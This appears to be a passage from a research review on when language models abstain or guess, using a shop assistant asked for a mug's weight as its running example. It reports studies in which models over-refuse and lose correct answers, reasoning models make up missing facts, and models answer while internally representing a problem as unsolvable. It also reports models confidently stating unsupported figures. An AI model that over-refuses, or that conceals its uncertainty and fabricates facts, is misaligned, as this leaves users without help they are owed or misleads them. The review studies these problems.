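An instruction not to speculate both gives the model a way to decline and suggests how sure it should be before answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these two effects using 12 versions of four small open models and 500 trivia questions. Moon varied the wording of a basic prompt that told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold, such as 75%.

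| Prompt | Questions declined, on average |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 75% | 20% |
| Same threshold, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Same threshold, written as point penalties | 24% |
| Same threshold, in two other paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| Same threshold, plus a request for a brief reply | 9% |

The "I abstain" line had a large effect even without any threshold, raising the share from 4% to 54%. The level of the threshold hardly mattered. Raising it from 50% to 90% should make a model decline more often, but with the line in place, the share fell by 0.8 percentage points. It had little room to rise because it started at 93%, but without the line it also fell, by 5.5 points.

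Asking the models for brief answers more than halved the share of questions they declined. Shops often want short replies from a chat assistant, and asking for them may make it less likely to decline a question when it lacks the answer.

Models that often refuse to answer also give fewer correct answers. When Moon told the same models never to abstain, they got about 47% of the questions right (calculated from the paper's scores). With the "I abstain" line and the 75% threshold, they answered 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right. For every 100 questions, they gave one or two wrong answers, but about 40 fewer right answers than when they never abstained. Moon also cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a larger model, declined 47% of questions even though the stated threshold was only 10%.

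A model loses few good answers by declining to state the weight of a particular handmade mug, but it loses more by declining questions about whole categories, such as whether stoneware is heavier than plastic. An instruction such as "Give this item's weight, size, material or scent only if the record states it" should therefore prevent fewer good answers than a general instruction not to guess.

Experiments that measure how an instruction not to speculate affects product copy are hard to find. Dai and colleagues told the models in CARTBench to leave unknowns open, and the models still made unsupported claims, but the models were not also tested without the instruction, so it is unclear how much it helped. An instruction can also backfire. When Asadi and colleagues told models to rely on the visual evidence, the models more often described pictures they had not been given.

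### Training on a model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early way to train a model to recognise what it doesn't know. The researchers asked the model questions with known answers, sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly, and trained it further on both groups. In the main version, each training example gave the correct answer, followed by a statement that the model was sure or unsure, depending on the group. In a variant called R-Tuning-R, the examples for questions the model had answered incorrectly contained a refusal instead of the answer.

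Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, supplies the correct answer to every question, so the model practises answering even when it lacks the knowledge. In tests on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, those trained with R-Tuning-R refused unanswerable questions at a very high rate, while those with ordinary fine-tuning rarely did.

Moon tried a later form of this training, in which the prompt also states how sure the model must be before answering. For each of 2,276 trivia questions, Moon estimated the chance that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, would answer correctly. The training rewarded an answer only if that chance exceeded the threshold in the prompt, which was 50% or 90%.

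The model did not learn a general rule. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen before, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. After training with four thresholds, it answered more questions at lower thresholds: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt undid the learned caution in both versions. At the 75% threshold, the first version went from answering 1% of questions to more than 90%, and the second version answered 93% with this line. A shop that relied on trained abstention could lose it by adding an ordinary style instruction. The result comes from one small model. A single run of the first training method on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave better scores at the 75% threshold.

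Ahmed and colleagues had a similar problem with images. A model trained to refuse questions about black images still answered most questions when the image was the wrong one. In both cases, the model learned to decline in the situations it was trained on but not in others that called for the same caution.

*CalibraRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that answer from retrieved documents, which is closer to what a shopping assistant does. The training encourages correct answers and appropriate abstention, and discourages wrong answers and unnecessary abstention. Discouraging unnecessary abstention matters because, according to Moon's review of earlier work, a model rewarded for abstaining may learn to abstain every time.

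The method also needs an estimate of the model's confidence. It uses the average probability of the tokens in the reply:

confidence = (sum of the probabilities of the generated tokens) / (number of tokens)

This average takes little computation, but it can be high even when the model is unsure of the figure. Suppose that in "The mug weighs 350 g", each word counts as one token, "350" has a probability of 0.10 and each of the other four has 0.95. The average is 0.78. For the bare reply "350 g", with the same probabilities, it is about 0.53. A shop using this measure would do better to check the probability of the number alone.

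### Reasoning models fill in what is missing

Some training for purposes other than abstention makes guessing more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the open model Tülu 3 through its training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then preference training improved abstention in most situations. But the model became worse at noticing when a question lacked necessary context, with a sharp fall during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. A model also lacks necessary context when it has to give a product's weight from a record that omits it.

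The last stage rewarded correct answers to maths problems and other tasks that software could check, and abstention fell again. The researchers also compared two *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models.

The reasoning models did worse even on maths and science. For some of these questions, the researchers took an ordinary problem and deleted everything before the final question, including the facts needed to answer it. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and then solved the resulting problem. Allowing one model, s1.1, up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

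The written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent that a problem is unsolvable but don't say so. Both findings fit Nguyen and colleagues' result that models contained information about which questions they could answer but often answered the others anyway. A reasoning model might therefore note that a record gives no weight, then state one in the product description. These experiments can't show whether developers have corrected this since early 2025.

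### Making a wrong answer cost something

Right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best strategy, as Kalai and colleagues showed, so they propose charging for errors. An examiner chooses a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

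This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gains by answering only when it is more confident than the target. The mug guess of 350 g is right one time in ten, so *p* is 0.1.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for the mug guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 |

Over 1,000 mugs, a target of 0.75 would lower the score for always guessing 350 g from about 100 to −2,600, while always declining would still score 0. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

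Penalizing errors can also change which model scores higher. In an article for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions, against −4 for the newer model.

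Examiners have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A shop could likewise set a low confidence target for a suggested colour match and a high one for the load a shelf can bear.

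They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Unlike Moon's small models, all four declined more often as the stated target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it. With an open rubric, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. This is good evidence that the choice of score affects which methods look worthwhile, but the experiment did not test whether developers would change what they build.

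The safeguard might not catch the mug guess. Wild guesses tend to vary between attempts, but a model that has learned the middle of the range may answer 350 g both times. The two answers would agree and still be wrong nine times out of ten.

A shop's software could also apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon had each small model answer every question, then estimate the chance that its answer was right. The software corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer below the threshold. At 50%, this let through 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right, while the "I abstain" line had let through only 7%. But when Moon made the corrections with one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, less familiar set at the 75% threshold, the results were worse than declining everything, so a shop would need checked examples from its own products.

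### "I don't know" or "usually 250 to 450 g"

If a shopper asks how much the potter's mug weighs, a model could give a more helpful reply than "I don't know", such as "The listing doesn't give a weight. Mugs of this kind usually weigh 250 to 450 g, and the potter can tell you the exact figure." That range is probably enough for a shopper who wants a mug under 500 g, and a shopper whose limit is 300 g would know to ask the potter.

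The range describes mugs in general, which a model can learn about from text, and the wording does not present it as the weight of the particular mug. The range can still be wrong, for example if the model learned it from unrepresentative listings, and a particular mug can fall outside even an accurate range.

The scoring proposal allows such replies. Kalai and colleagues describe a goal called *behavioural calibration*, in which a model gives the most useful response that it is at least *t* confident in. In the mug example, the weights are spread evenly over 200 g, so a range of 150 g, such as 275 to 425 g, has a 75% chance of including the true weight. If *t* is 0.75, the model could give that range but not a single figure. The examiner would also have to reward narrow ranges, since "between 1 g and 10 kg" would otherwise always earn full marks.

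None of the experiments above compares flat refusal with giving a typical range labelled as such. Moon's prompt allowed only an answer or "I abstain", and the definition in AbstentionBench treats a bare refusal and a helpful partial answer alike. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to express uncertainty, but their experiment did not test them. They also warn that stated probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain" of a birthday. These studies therefore don't show how useful shoppers find a typical range, or whether some would remember it as a fact about the mug they bought.

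The evidence here that users dislike hedging is only indirect. In *Machine Bullshit*, evaluators were more satisfied with an assistant that admitted uncertainty less often, but they may have liked its good news rather than its confidence.

The best way to handle missing information also depends on the task. A product description can leave out the weight, since listing everything the record lacks would make it tedious, but a shopper who asks about the weight needs an answer.

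### What the developers' own rules ask for

OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to match its Model Spec, a published document about how its models should behave (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). According to an OpenAI article by Kalai and colleagues, the Model Spec treats expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification as better than giving confident information that may be wrong. It ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before answering.

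Anthropic's current constitution for Claude dates from January 2026 and replaced a 2023 list of principles (Fortune, 2026). In the June 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge a lack of knowledge when relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Stating "The mug weighs 350 g" would break this rule if the model had only a rough idea of the weight. Anthropic also lists "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats" among the faults that make Claude less useful, and says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe choice.

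Under the honesty section, Claude should never try to create "false impressions of itself". The section doesn't mention smelling or touching products, but a shopping assistant that told a customer "I love the cedar scent" on its own behalf would create such an impression. A draft review is a harder case because the honesty rules cover only *sincere assertions*, meaning claims that Claude makes as its own. They don't cover *performative* ones, such as a persuasive essay that a user requests, when both sides know the text doesn't express Claude's views. By that reasoning, Claude could draft a dog owner's shampoo review without lying to the user who asked for it. Separate rules about harm to others cover whether Claude should help someone publish a false review.

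These documents set out how the companies want their models to behave, but tests show that the models sometimes don't behave that way. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both overconfident on SimpleQA even when the prompt stated the penalty for errors. The second-hand figures for GPT-5.5, a later model, also suggest overconfidence. These tests did not compare models trained with and without the documents, so they can't show how much the written rules help. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe introduced a set of tests that measures more directly how well models follow the Model Spec.
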